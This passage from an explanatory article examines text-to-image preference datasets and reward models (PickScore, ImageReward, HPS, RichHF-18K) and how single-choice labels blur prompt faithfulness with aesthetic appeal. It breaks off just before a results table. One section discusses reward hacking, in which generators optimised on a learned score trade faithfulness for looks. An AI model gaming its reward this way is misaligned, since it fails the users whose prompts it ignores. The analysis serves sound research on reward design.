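# Separating faithfulness to the prompt from aesthetic appeal in text-to-image preference data

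## What is being separated, and how does a choice between two images become a reward?

A text-to-image generator, such as Stable Diffusion, makes an image from a written description called the prompt. Since 2023, researchers have tuned and ranked generators with scores learned from people's choices. A person picks one of two or more images made from the same prompt, and a model learns to predict such picks. The best-known early collections of these choices are the Human Preference Dataset, Pick-a-Pic and ImageReward. Most of the data in use are single-choice data, which record only the pick or an overall ranking, not the reason for it. Later collections, starting with RichHF-18K, contain rich feedback, in which annotators score each quality separately and mark the faulty parts of the image and the words of the prompt that the image does not match.

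### Three ways to fail one prompt

A lovely image generated from the prompt "a red teapot to the left of two white cups" might have soft window light, careful composition and flawless crockery, but show a blue teapot. The image fails in faithfulness, which is how closely an image matches what the prompt asks for. Many researchers call this text-image alignment.

If the teapot is red but has two spouts, the image includes everything in the prompt and is still beautifully lit, but the object is wrong. The image lacks plausibility, which means freedom from artifacts such as extra fingers, distorted objects or garbled lettering. If the red teapot has one spout, but the lighting is flat and everything is pushed into a corner of the frame, the image is correct but dull. It lacks aesthetic appeal, which is how attractive people find an image regardless of whether it is correct.

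Annotators need stricter definitions than these. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023), which introduced RichHF-18K, lists the prompt errors to look for: a missing object, or a wrong attribute, action, number or position. Its list of artifacts covers distorted bodies and objects, nonsensical text and excessive blur, but most entries add "unless specified in the text caption". An extra spout on a teapot is therefore an artifact unless the prompt asks for two spouts, in which case it is required. Plausibility depends mostly on the image, but annotators still need the prompt to judge it.

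Aesthetic appeal is harder to separate from image quality. In *Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) had annotators judge aesthetics by criteria including composition, colour matching, atmosphere and clarity, and judge blur and distorted hands separately as "detail quality". A blurry image could therefore lose marks under both. In one pair from the paper, the more attractive image gets the boats on a river wrong and the plainer one gets them right, so the preferred image depends on whether annotators are judging aesthetics or faithfulness to the prompt.

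The meaning of "fidelity" varies between papers. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) uses "semantic fidelity" to mean faithfulness to the prompt, while *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists fidelity separately from alignment and quality.

### What preference models are for

A preference model takes a prompt and an image and returns a number. Training on single-choice data raises that number for images people chose and lowers it for images they passed over. PickScore, ImageReward and HPS (Human Preference Score) are the standard examples. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) name four uses for such a model in *Pick-a-Pic*.

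One use of these scores is to rank generators. Kirstain and colleagues turned PickScore's predicted choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players, for 45 generator configurations. Another use is to pick the best of several images. The same team made a hundred images for each prompt, using different starting noise and wordings, and kept the one with the highest score.

Preference models also filter training data. In *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) grouped existing generated images by prompt and kept the top-scoring image in a group if it scored far enough above the rest. They used the reverse rule to collect low-scoring images, and added "Weird image." to the start of those captions. Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned on both sets, learned to associate the phrase with bad images, which let users steer the model away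 from them.

The remaining use is as a reward, meaning any score that a generator is trained or steered to raise. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) lists the methods. ReFL trains the generator directly on the gradient of ImageReward. Flow-GRPO uses reinforcement learning on PickScore and a composition test, and several other methods use versions of HPS. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) adds an indirect method, in which developers use a preference model's scores for candidate images to build "better" and "worse" training pairs.

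These uses differ in how much errors in the score affect them. When the score is used to rank generators, an error can place a generator one position too high. Selecting the best of a hundred images picks the highest score, mistaken or not, and training over thousands of steps searches much further for high scores.

### From two images to a score

Most of these models start from CLIP, a system that compares pictures with text. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained its two networks together on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. Cosine similarity measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. For each batch of N pairs, training raises it for the N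 true pairs and lowers it for the N² − N mismatched ones. The similarity between a prompt and an image then gives a measure of faithfulness without human ratings, though a rough one, partly because CLIP reduces the whole prompt and the whole image to one vector each. Zhang and colleagues object that preference models built on this comparison lose a lot of detail. The training also didn't directly teach CLIP to tell a normal hand from one with six fingers.

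PickScore keeps this architecture and trains it further on people's choices. For a prompt x and an image y, the score is

s(x, y) = E_txt(x) · E_img(y) · T

where E_txt and E_img are the two encoders, the dot between them is the inner product, and T is a multiplier that CLIP learned, its "temperature". For vectors of length one the inner product is the cosine, which never exceeds 1, so T does the stretching. Radford and colleagues capped the multiplier at 100. At that value a cosine gap of 0.01 becomes a score gap of 1.

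Given two images y₁ and y₂, a softmax turns their scores into a predicted probability that the person picks y₁:

p̂₁ = exp s(x, y₁) / [exp s(x, y₁) + exp s(x, y₂)]

and p̂₂ is the remainder. The label p is [1, 0] if the person chose y₁, [0, 1] if they chose y₂, and [0.5, 0.5] for a tie. The loss, the quantity that training reduces, measures how far the prediction lies from the label:

L = p₁(log p₁ − log p̂₁) + p₂(log p₂ − log p̂₂)

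For a clear choice of y₁, L reduces to −log p̂₁, which is 0.69 when the scores are equal. If the chosen image scores one point higher than the other, its predicted probability is 73% and the loss falls to 0.31. If it scores one point lower, the loss is 1.31. For a tie, the loss is zero only when the scores are equal, and a one-point gap gives a loss of 0.12. The slope of L with respect to the score of y₁ is p̂₁ − p₁, so training raises the chosen image's score and lowers the other's by the same amount, most strongly where the prediction was most wrong. Kirstain and colleagues also give less weight to each example from a frequent prompt, so that a few popular prompts do not dominate.

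With two images, the softmax depends only on the difference between their scores. This makes it the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every item a hidden strength and treats each choice as a noisy comparison of strengths (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) used this model to fit a reward to people's choices between short video clips.

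Adding ten points to the score of every image made for one prompt changes none of the predicted choices, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains for this kind of model. The choices therefore do not determine whether an image that scores 22 for the teapot prompt is better than one that scores 20 for a portrait prompt. The filter of Wu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing only images made for the same prompt, but a single cut-off for a whole dataset would not.

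### What one label hides

The following numbers are an illustration, not a published result. Suppose that people choose according to

reward = w_f × faithfulness + w_a × appeal

and leave plausibility aside. Image A scores 5 for faithfulness and 3 for appeal, and image B scores 3 and 5. With w_f = 0.3 and w_a = 0.7, A totals 3.6 and B totals 4.4. The gap of 0.8 means that people choose A about 31% of the time and B about 69%.

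When someone picks B, the dataset records the choice but not the reason for it. The person may care mostly about looks, may care mostly about the prompt but have chosen carelessly, or may have noticed a second spout in A, which the formula does not include. Ties are also ambiguous, because Pick-a-Pic users could mark one whenever they had no strong preference, whether the two images were nearly identical or the choice between a correct image and a beautiful one was hard.

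Asking a thousand more people about the same pair would fix the 31% precisely and still not reveal the weights. A leads by two points on one quality and trails by two on the other, so the percentage depends only on w_a − w_f. Very different weights fit it equally well. They come apart on another kind of pair, where the images are equally attractive and one is two points more faithful:

| w_f | w_a | Choose A over B | Choose the more faithful of two equally attractive images |
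|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 31% | 55% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 31% | 65% |
| 1.0 | 1.4 | 31% | 88% |

(The weights need not add up to one. In a Bradley–Terry model larger weights simply mean less random choices.)

Single-choice data can therefore carry information about the separate weights if the pairs vary in the right way, but often they may not. For example, most competent generators will satisfy the Pick-a-Pic prompt "female portrait photo" every time. When both images are equally faithful, the w_f term cancels and the choice is evidence only about the other terms. Suppose 20 pairs in 1,000 differ in faithfulness, by one point each, and w_a is already known. The standard error on the estimate of w_f is then at least 0.45, larger than the true weight of 0.3. If all 1,000 pairs differed by a point, it could fall to about 0.06. A similar problem arises when the more faithful image is nearly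 always the more attractive one, because either weight can then explain the choices.

Xu and colleagues recover weights from human choices with a model called VisionReward. The model answers 61 yes-or-no questions about each image and subtracts one image's answers from the other's, so a question with the same answer for both images contributes zero. Logistic regression on about 44,000 human choices then fits a weight to each question. These choices come from single-choice datasets, but the model learned to answer the questions from separate human annotations. The team collected about 3 million answers about images and trained the model on a balanced sample of 97,680. PickScore has no such list of qualities, so its training has to find whatever distinguishes winners from losers inside two vectors.

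Raters also differ from each other. If half of them use the weights above and the other half use the reverse, 0.7 for faithfulness and 0.3 for appeal, the pooled choices between A and B split evenly. This looks like indifference, although every rater tends to prefer one of the images. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves more generally that standard preference learning averages over any context missing from the data and ranks the options by how often each would beat the others.

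Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, use the same weighted sum in a Bradley–Terry model of choice. They study direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a generator on chosen and rejected images without a separate preference model. They argue that if B wins overall despite being less faithful, training on that pair teaches the generator to be less faithful. This seems right for a single pair, but across a whole dataset, pairs that the more faithful image wins push the other way. The net effect therefore depends on the mix of pairs, which can't be determined from the labels alone.

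A weighted sum may also misdescribe how people choose. Someone who needs a red teapot may reject every blue one, however beautiful, and a fixed trade-off between qualities can't represent that rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* treats the Bradley–Terry model as a local approximation to a complex process, which is probably the safest way to read the example too.

### When the score becomes the target

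Training a generator to maximise a preference model's prediction can make its images less faithful to the prompt, even if the model predicts people's choices well. If faithfulness has a weight of 0.3 and appeal a weight of 0.7, an image that loses two points of faithfulness and gains one of appeal scores 0.1 higher. A model that had learned these weights perfectly would reward the generator for making that trade repeatedly.

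Whether this is reward hacking depends on what the reward was meant to measure. Reward hacking means raising the reward without improving that quality, or while damaging it. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor results on the true reward. It calls a proxy unhackable if raising it can never lower the true reward, and proves that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two rewards is constant. Practically every useful score is therefore hackable in principle, though ordinary training may not go far enough to hack it. For images, *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) offers a practical test, which is whether human judges like the images less as the scores rise.

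By that test, a generator that makes beautiful blue teapots has not hacked its reward if people really do prefer them, though it has still failed the person who asked for red. Such an image could have two different causes. The people who supplied the choices may have given up faithfulness for looks, in which case an accurate reward model passes their trade-off on. Or the model may weight appeal more heavily than the choosers did. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) studied how this second problem arises when agents learn from preferences. Noisy choices made the learned reward worse, as did features that had not caused the choices. Optimising that reward then produced behaviour with a high learned reward and a low true one.

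*AutoRubric-T2I* attributes the same problem in image generation to the use of a single score, which combines correctness, layout and visual quality. It gives the example of an image that scores highly but violates the prompt, from a generator optimised for HPSv3, a recent preference model. One selected image cannot show how often this happens or which of the two faults caused it. It also leaves open whether models trained on single-choice labels reward polished but unfaithful images.

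## What were people asked when they chose between images?

The datasets behind PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS models all record which image someone preferred, but the people choosing had different tasks. Some were users who chose between images they had requested, without instructions. Others were hired annotators who followed a written guide to judge images made from other people's prompts. Two of these guides cover cases where the better-made image fits the prompt less well, and both mostly favour the better-made image.

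### Users picking images for themselves

Wu and colleagues built the first Human Preference Dataset, now called HPD v1, from the chat history of a channel on the Stable Foundation Discord server, where a bot ran Stable Diffusion. A user sent a prompt and the bot returned several images, usually four. To get a refined version of one, the user sent it back to the bot with the same prompt. The team treated the image sent back as the user's choice and the rest of the batch as rejected. The dataset contains 25,205 choices among 98,807 images, made by 2,659 users.

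These users were choosing which image to develop and were not asked which one they preferred, so their choice might not match their preference. Someone might choose an image with a good composition and a bad hand, hoping that the next version would fix the hand, and the dataset would then record that image as the winner, bad hand included.

The images in a batch came from one request, so they presumably differed mainly in the random noise each started from. Images like these often share mistakes, such as a teapot on the wrong side of the cups, and a choice among them then gives no evidence about that part of the prompt. Each choice also ranks the winner above the other images but doesn't rank the losers against each other, so the choices yield 73,602 usable pairs in total. Outsiders found the choices hard to guess, with human judges matching the user's pick 42% of the time, compared with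 26% for random guessing.

Kirstain and colleagues built a web app to collect the choices in Pick-a-Pic. A user typed a prompt, saw two images, and selected the preferred one or marked a tie. The app replaced the rejected image with a new one, and the user kept choosing until they changed the prompt. In a pilot, the team also tried showing two or four images without a tie option, but two images with ties gave the best agreement between raters and kept users most engaged. The training set for PickScore has 583,747 examples from 37,523 prompts by 4,375 unpaid users, whom the team reached through social media.

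The app did not define "preferred". Its users also knew what they had meant by their prompts, which the dataset does not record. Kirstain and colleagues point out that a user starts with an idea for an image, which may be incomplete, and writes a prompt that may leave out details. Suppose someone types "female portrait photo" while picturing a black-and-white photo of an old woman. If they pick the image closest to that idea, they are judging faithfulness to what they meant, but anyone reading the dataset would take the choice for a matter of taste.

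The team's friends and colleagues, acting as expert annotators, scored 68.0% when they predicted users' picks, compared with 56.8% for random guessing. Kirstain and colleagues say the experts' score was modest because they didn't know the user's idea and motivation. But differences in taste would also lower the score, and the two effects can't be separated using these percentages.

Pick-a-Pic's pairs are also more varied than HPD v1's. The app used several generators, including Stable Diffusion 2.1 and versions of Stable Diffusion XL, and varied their guidance scale, a setting for how strongly the prompt steers the image. Images made at a scale of 9 usually beat images made at 3. Raising the scale tends to change both how an image looks and how closely it follows the prompt, so these wins don't show whether users cared about appearance or faithfulness to the prompt.

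### Separate ratings that the model did not use

Hired annotators have no picture in mind when they first read a prompt, so researchers have to tell them what to look for. The most detailed guide is from *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023), whose annotators worked for a professional data-labelling company. The prompts came from DiffusionDB, a public collection of Stable Diffusion users' prompts and images, and each prompt had four to nine images.

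Annotators first rated every image from 1 to 7 on overall quality, text-image alignment (faithfulness) and fidelity. Fidelity mainly means plausibility. The guide's examples of errors include a Spider-Man with more than two legs and a person eating noodles with their hands. But the top score also requires a "beautiful and coordinated" picture, and the bottom score is for an obvious error that seriously spoils the picture's beauty or coordination. The fidelity scale therefore mixes plausibility with aesthetic appeal, and no scale covers appeal alone. Annotators also ticked boxes for problems such as blur, malformed bodies and violent or sexual content.

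They then dragged the images into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot. The system rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier scores, presumably the overall ones, since one image can score higher than another on alignment but lower on fidelity. Two images in the same slot counted as a tie, so nine images could give at most 32 ordered pairs out of 36. The finished dataset has 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts.

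Under the guide, fidelity and harmlessness outweigh alignment for most tasks, so an image that does better on those two should usually rank higher even if it fits the prompt less well. But an image that clearly fits the prompt better and is only slightly worse on the other two should rank first, provided it has no sensitive content and no errors in a person's body.

Under this guide, if the prompt asks for a red teapot, a flawless blue one should beat a red one with two spouts, provided the annotator considers the extra spout a serious error. If the red teapot only has a slightly crooked handle, the exception applies and the red one should win. The exception often doesn't apply to pictures of people. Annotators reported body problems in about 21% of images, averaged over the categories of prompt. As written, the rule mostly puts plausibility ahead of faithfulness, and it puts beauty ahead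 of faithfulness only to the extent that annotators counted beauty as part of fidelity.

ImageReward's annotators rated alignment with the prompt and fidelity separately, and they also ranked the images overall. Xu and colleagues trained the model only on the rankings, using the same Bradley–Terry comparison as PickScore. The separate ratings could therefore affect the model only through the rankings, in which annotators had already weighed alignment against fidelity.

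Usually only one annotator ranked the images for a given prompt, and an inspector checked the work. On a separate set of 778 pairs that several people judged, two annotators agreed 65.3% of the time. Individual labels therefore depend a good deal on who made them, even with a long guide.

### A rule that puts looks first

HPD v2 was partly a response to problems with these collections. In *Human Preference Score v2*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) objected that the earlier images came mainly from Stable Diffusion and its variants. They also found that prompts occurring more than fifty times made up only 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts but accounted for 34.9% of its examples. HPD v2 uses images from nine generators, along with captioned everyday photographs from COCO Captions.

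The team hired 57 contractors with no special training in judging art. Fifty ranked images and seven checked the rankings. For the training data, one person ranked four images for each prompt. For the test data, ten people ranked each group of nine or ten images.

The paper gives conflicting counts. Its abstract reports 798,090 choices on 433,760 "pairs of images", while its datasheet reports 433,760 images and 789,090 choices. The group sizes support 798,090 choices and 433,760 images:

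- The training data has 107,515 groups of four images, which makes 430,060 images. Four ranked images give six pairs, so there are 645,090 choices.
- The test data has 300 groups of nine images and 100 groups of ten, which makes 3,700 images. Ten people ranked each group, which gives 153,000 choices.

"Pairs" in the abstract therefore seems to be a mistake for "images", and two digits seem to be swapped in the datasheet. The paper's list of images by source adds up to only 409,576, which neither mistake would explain.

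The guide asks contractors to consider the prompt and rank the images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal". It says that the task has two main aspects, text-image alignment and image quality, and encourages personal preference. It then gives principles for balancing the two:

- If image A is better than image B in aesthetic appeal and fidelity, A ranks higher, even if B fits the prompt better. A also ranks higher if B is severely distorted or blurry, again even if B fits the prompt better. Fidelity here seems to mean freedom from distortion and blur.
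- If the images are fairly similar in looks and the annotator has no clear personal preference, the annotator should read the prompt carefully and rank more by how well each image fits it.

One of the guide's examples uses the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head." The first image has elf ears instead of horns. The second is blurry, with severe structural faults and repeated parts. The guide ranks the first image higher, although it lacks the one unusual feature the prompt asked for. Many people would probably make the same choice, since the second image sounds close to unusable. But the principle is broader than this example, because its first sentence does not require the losing image to be distorted. The other image only has to be more attractive and better made.

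The guide illustrates the second principle with a prompt for a ginger mouse working as a mechanic in blue overalls. Annotators who can't choose between the two images by preference should rank first the image that shows a mouse mechanic, as the prompt specifies.

Under ImageReward's guide, a clear match to the prompt can outweigh a small defect, but in HPD v2 the match to the prompt counts only when the images look about equally good. *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the scoring models used with image generators, also describes the HPD v2 instructions as putting image quality ahead of text-image alignment.

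The rule does not say which image should win if one is more beautiful and the other less distorted, or how large a difference in looks has to be before the prompt stops mattering. The checks on annotators were also fairly loose. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test, and the team sometimes hired people who disagreed with the checkers if they could explain their decisions. Wu and colleagues' guide can't show how often contractors applied the rule, or whether different wording would have changed their choices.

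Translation may also have added errors. Another principle in the guide warns that machine translation can garble proper names and advises annotators to look them up. ImageReward's annotators also had machine translations, into Chinese, and could ignore a phrase they did not understand if they thought it did not affect the score. Translation mistakes affect judgements of faithfulness much more than judgements of looks, because annotators hardly need the text to judge how an image looks.

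### Prompts without their style words

Wu and colleagues also edited the prompts before generating any images. Users of Stable Diffusion often add the names of artists and websites to a prompt, hoping for a better picture. About 15% of the prompts in DiffusionDB name the illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% include "artstation", a website for artists. The team had ChatGPT remove words unrelated to the main content, such as those about resolution, light, image quality, artists and platforms, and rewrite the rest as one sentence.

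One original prompt combines "queen goddess isis" with a string of styles, including "renaissance oil painting" and "hyperrealist". The cleaned version is only a request for a regal depiction of the Egyptian goddess Isis. The team removed style words because they often contradict each other, which makes faithfulness hard to judge, and because they are unfair to generators that weren't trained on them. Both reasons seem sound, and it is also easier to check an image against a short, clear sentence.

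But the cleaning also changes what counts as an error. Under the original prompt, a photograph-like image of Isis doesn't meet the request for an oil painting, though it satisfies "hyperrealist". Under the cleaned prompt, a photograph and an oil painting are equally faithful, so an annotator who prefers one is expressing a taste. Some style words remain, such as "a digital painting" in another cleaned prompt. Where style words were removed, the choices contain less information about faithfulness and more about appeal. This would suit the datasheet's stated purpose of research on "human aesthetic preference".

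### Ranking four images by the rule

An invented example shows what a preference model could learn from the HPD v2 rule. Four images of the teapot and cups have scores out of five for appeal and faithfulness, with plausibility left aside:

| Image | Appeal | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 |
| Q | 4.8 | 5 |
| R | 3 | 5 |
| S | 2 | 4 |

Suppose that an annotator treats a gap in appeal of less than 0.5 as close. Only P and Q are that close, so the prompt decides between them and Q wins. In every other pair the more attractive image wins. The ranking is Q, P, R, S, which a training program splits into six separate comparisons:

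| Pair | Gap in appeal | Winner | More faithful image |
|---|---|---|---|
| P and Q | 0.2 | Q | Q |
| P and R | 2 | P | R |
| P and S | 3 | P | S |
| Q and R | 1.8 | Q | equal |
| Q and S | 2.8 | Q | Q |
| R and S | 1 | R | R |

In two of the six pairs the less faithful image wins, so a model trained on them learns to score P above R and S. In three pairs the more faithful image wins, but in two of those it is also the more attractive one, so faithfulness decides only the comparison between P and Q. A model that ignored the prompt and scored only appeal would predict five of the six results correctly. One that scored only faithfulness would get three right and two wrong, and could not rank Q and R, which are equally faithful.

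Such pairs can also arise without the rule. An annotator who added the two scores with equal weight would rank the images Q, R, P, S, so P would still beat the more faithful S. In this example, the rule raises the number of such pairs from one to two. How often they occur in HPD v2 depends on the real images. A strong generator may beat a weak one on every quality, in which case the rule makes no difference.

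The ranking alone also doesn't show whether the annotator followed the instruction or had a moderate taste for attractive images. A weighted sum gives the same order whenever the weight on faithfulness is between about 7% and 67% of the weight on appeal. The weights of 0.3 and 0.7 from the earlier example fall within that range.

A rule like this can also produce circular preferences. Suppose three more images have appeal scores of 5, 4.6 and 4.2 and faithfulness scores of 2, 3 and 4. The first two are close in appeal, so the second wins on faithfulness. The second and third are also close, so the third wins. But the first and third are 0.8 apart, so the first wins on appeal. No ranking can satisfy all three results, and no model that gives each image a single score can either. An annotator who has to submit a ranking must break the rule for at least one pair, and the dataset does not record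 which.

### Keeping only the pairs that people agree on

*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) extends HPD v2 into HPDv3, a dataset of 1.08 million images and 1.17 million comparisons. The new dataset adds images from newer generators, high-quality photographs, and choices made by users of Midjourney, a commercial image generator. For most of the new pairs, 9 to 19 annotators each saw the prompt and two images and selected the image they preferred. To qualify, annotators had to agree with professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs, drawn from 600 that the artists had judged.

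Ma and colleagues asked annotators to weigh detail, text, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, and then choose the image they preferred. Annotators were told to ignore image size. The only guidance on how much weight to give the prompt was "do not only consider the text and image correlation", and the instruction had no rule for conflicts like the one in HPD v2. Elsewhere, Ma and colleagues list the criteria as prompt alignment, aesthetic quality and overall coherence.

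Annotators may have worked quickly. In two sample records, they took an average of 9.6 and 5.7 seconds to judge a pair, and the fastest responses took about one second. Two records are too few to describe a dataset of this size. Still, five or ten seconds is long enough to see which image looks better but may be too short to check a long caption against both.

The team kept only pairs on which annotators largely agreed. The paper gives the threshold as 90% in some places and 95% in others, with 95% for the pairs used in training. The threshold applies to a confidence score, not the share of votes. In one sample record, eight of nine votes (89%) received a confidence of 0.98.

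Such a filter should remove many pairs in which faithfulness and appeal conflict, though this is an inference that Ma and colleagues did not measure. In the earlier example, an attractive image B beat a more faithful image A about 69% of the time. If nine people judged this pair independently and the filter required at least eight of them to agree, it would keep the pair about 18% of the time. If one image instead led by two points on both qualities, it would win about 88% of individual votes under the same weights, and the filter would keep the pair about 71% of the time.

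The filter would also leave fewer conflicts between faithfulness and appeal, and make those that remain more one-sided. The attractive image would win more than 99% of the conflicting pairs that pass, because eight votes out of nine for the faithful image would be extremely rare. The filter amplifies the majority's preference, so if the weights favoured faithfulness, it would amplify that instead.

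Agreement figures from HPD v2 support the first part of this argument. Its annotators agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a generator whose images they ranked much lower, but on only 65.2% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor 1.4. Agreement was high where one image was plainly better overall, but the figures don't show whether the disputed pairs involved a conflict between qualities or just two similar images. Finding out would require separate ratings for pairs that the filter had discarded.

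The HPDv3 team chose 57,759 photographs from the top tenth of each category by predicted aesthetic score. A vision-language model wrote a caption for each, and generators made competing images from those captions. A photograph should match a caption written from it, and these photographs had also been selected for their looks. When people preferred one of them to a generated image, it probably had the advantage in both faithfulness and appeal, so the choice does little to separate the two.

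The filter covers less than half of the data that trained the HPSv3 model. Of about 1.52 million training pairs, 652,000 came from the new annotation. The rest included 350,000 pairs from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 that a separate filtering model selected from HPD v2, 150,000 choices by Midjourney users and 120,000 pairs from ImageReward's dataset. So the older instructions, including the rule that puts looks first, still influence the newer score.

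*HPSv3++* (2026) describes a successor dataset, HPDv3++, that changes both the pairs and the question. Its annotators compared images from a single generator, Qwen-Image, because pairing images from generators with very different capabilities may encourage reward hacking. They chose separately on how well the images followed the text (about 95,000 pairs) and on aesthetic quality (about 117,000 pairs). The paper contrasts this with earlier datasets that collected only one overall label, but that description doesn't quite fit ImageReward, whose annotators had rated alignment separately in 2023. The aesthetic question in HPDv3++ also covers correct anatomy and physical common sense, so the dataset doesn't separate appeal from plausibility.

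## How does rich feedback record artifacts, prompt errors and aesthetics separately?

HPDv3++ had annotators judge faithfulness and aesthetics separately, but they only chose between two images, so the dataset does not record what was wrong with the rejected image. RichHF-18K (2023) instead had annotators examine one image at a time.

### Annotating one image

Suppose a generator is given the prompt "a red teapot to the left of two white cups" and produces a beautifully lit picture of a blue teapot with two spouts. The web interface that Liang and colleagues built shows this picture beside the prompt. The annotator clicks on the second spout to mark an artifact, then places another kind of point on the blue teapot to mark a region that contradicts the prompt. Next, the annotator clicks the word "red" in the prompt. Finally, the annotator gives four scores from 1 to 5. This picture might get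 2 for plausibility, 3 for text-image alignment (faithfulness), 5 for aesthetics and 3 for overall quality.

Each click stands for a disk with a radius of 1/20 of the image's height. In a square image, one disk covers about 0.8% of the area, so a bad hand may need one click, while a distorted body may need several. The team chose points over boxes because annotators could place points much faster, and a few disks can cover a region of any shape.

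Annotators mark regions and words on the same screen where they give scores, so that they base the scores on what they have marked. Someone who has just clicked on "red" is unlikely to forget the colour when scoring alignment. Annotation took around 3,000 hours in total, or a little over three minutes for each of roughly 54,000 annotations, compared with a few seconds per pair in HPDv3's sample records.

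Aesthetic appeal gets the least detail. Annotators score it but mark no regions or words for it, and the written definitions cover only artifacts and misalignment. Some of this is probably unavoidable, because flaws like flat lighting or a cramped composition affect the whole image.

### Where an artifact ends and a prompt error begins

Besides distorted bodies and objects, nonsensical text and excessive blur, the definition of an artifact covers missing or additional body parts, misspelled words, anything unrealistic or hard to understand, and any artifact not listed. Focusing on one part of the image does not count as blur. Because of the exception "unless specified in the text caption", the same teapot can get different labels under different prompts:

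| Prompt asks for | Image shows | Artifact | Prompt error |
|---|---|---|---|
| a teapot | two spouts | yes, on the second spout | no |
| a teapot with two spouts | two spouts | no | no |
| a teapot with two spouts | one spout | no | yes, on the word "two" |

Some faults still belong to both categories. If the prompt asks for a sign reading "tea" and the image shows "tae", the text is misspelled and also contradicts the prompt. There is no exception for blur that the user asked for, so under a literal reading it is an artifact.

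The definitions of misalignment also specify where annotators should click. For a wrong attribute or action, they click both the word and the region of the image. For a missing object, a wrong number or a wrong position, they need only click the word. If the image has one white cup instead of two, the annotator marks "two" and may leave the image unmarked. The marked words are therefore a more complete record of prompt errors than the marked regions. Liang and colleagues acknowledge some ambiguity in how to label objects missing from the image.

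Word marks have a weakness too, because every word counts the same. One prompt in the paper describes a close-up of a fat orange cat with lasagna in its mouth, "shot on Leica M6". The final labels mark "fat", "lasagna", "Leica" and "M6" as errors. The missing lasagna therefore counts as one marked word and the camera as two, even though hardly anyone could identify the camera from a generated picture.

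### Combining three annotators

Three people annotate each image, and the team merges their answers differently for each kind of label. For scores, it takes the mean and rescales it to run from 0 to 1, so alignment scores of 3, 4 and 4 become 0.67. For words, it takes a majority vote. For clicks, it turns each person's disks into a map of the image and averages the three maps into a heatmap. Each image has one heatmap for artifacts and one for misalignment. If a marked point counts as 1 and an unmarked one as 0, a spot that one person marked gets 1/3 and a spot that everyone marked gets 1.

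These rules differ in how they treat an objection from a single annotator. Suppose only one of the three annotators thinks the teapot is too orange to count as red. Her low score pulls down the average for alignment, and her clicks stay on the heatmap at 1/3, but the vote removes her mark on the word "red". So at least two annotators objected to any word marked in the finished dataset, while a faint patch on a heatmap may come from only one.

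### A sample from Pick-a-Pic

Liang and colleagues took their images from Pick-a-Pic. They used PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures, to label each image as photorealistic or not and as mainly showing a human, an animal, an object, an indoor scene or an outdoor scene. They used these labels to draw a varied sample of 17,000 images, most of them photorealistic, and split it at random into 16,000 for training and 1,000 for validation. The final training set is about 300 images smaller because they removed inappropriate content. The test set is another 1,000 images from Pick-a-Pic's own test set.

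All 27 annotators could read English and had training and calibration before they started. They could look up unfamiliar names online and skip prompts full of strange concepts. The team dropped prompts with fewer than three words or more than twenty. This saved time, but it left the dataset without long prompts containing a dozen requirements, where prompt errors would presumably be most common.

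Only about 10% of the images were free of artifacts. This figure reflects the generators available by 2023, mainly versions of Stable Diffusion, and annotators who tended to mark faces and hands more than necessary. Of the 995 images in the test set, 69 have an empty artifact heatmap, meaning that none of the three annotators clicked on an artifact, and 144 have an empty misalignment heatmap.

### Predicting the annotations

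Liang and colleagues trained a model called RAHF (Rich Automatic Human Feedback) to predict all these labels for new images, partly so they could use its scores to improve another generator, Muse. RAHF cuts the image into small square patches and turns each patch and each piece of the prompt into a vector, or token. Self-attention layers then process all the tokens together, so the token for "red" can draw on the patches that show the teapot. CLIP, by contrast, encodes the image and the prompt separately.

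RAHF outputs heatmaps, scores and a copy of the prompt with problem words marked. To produce a heatmap, it puts the image tokens back into their grid and enlarges the grid to the size of the picture. To produce a score, it reduces the grid to a single number between 0 and 1. To mark the words, a text decoder writes the prompt out again and adds the suffix "_0" to each word it predicts annotators would mark. If the prompt is "a yellow cat" and the picture shows a black cat, the correct output is "a yellow_0 cat". Training minimises a weighted sum of the errors on all three outputs.

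The team built two versions of the model. One has seven output heads, for two heatmaps, four scores and the rewritten prompt. The other has three heads and puts the name of the task, such as "implausibility heatmap", in front of the prompt. In the seven-head version, every head uses the same processed tokens, but naming the task lets the attention layers process the image differently for each task. Naming the task raised the correlation between predicted and human artifact heatmaps from 0.43 to 0.56, and made little difference to most of the scores.

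Researchers usually evaluate the scores with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the images in the same order as the annotators and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The table below gives test-set results for the version of RAHF that names the task and for a newer model from *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025), trained on the same annotations. It also includes two baselines that Liang and colleagues fine-tuned on RichHF-18K. One of them, ResNet-50, is an image network that does not receive the prompt.

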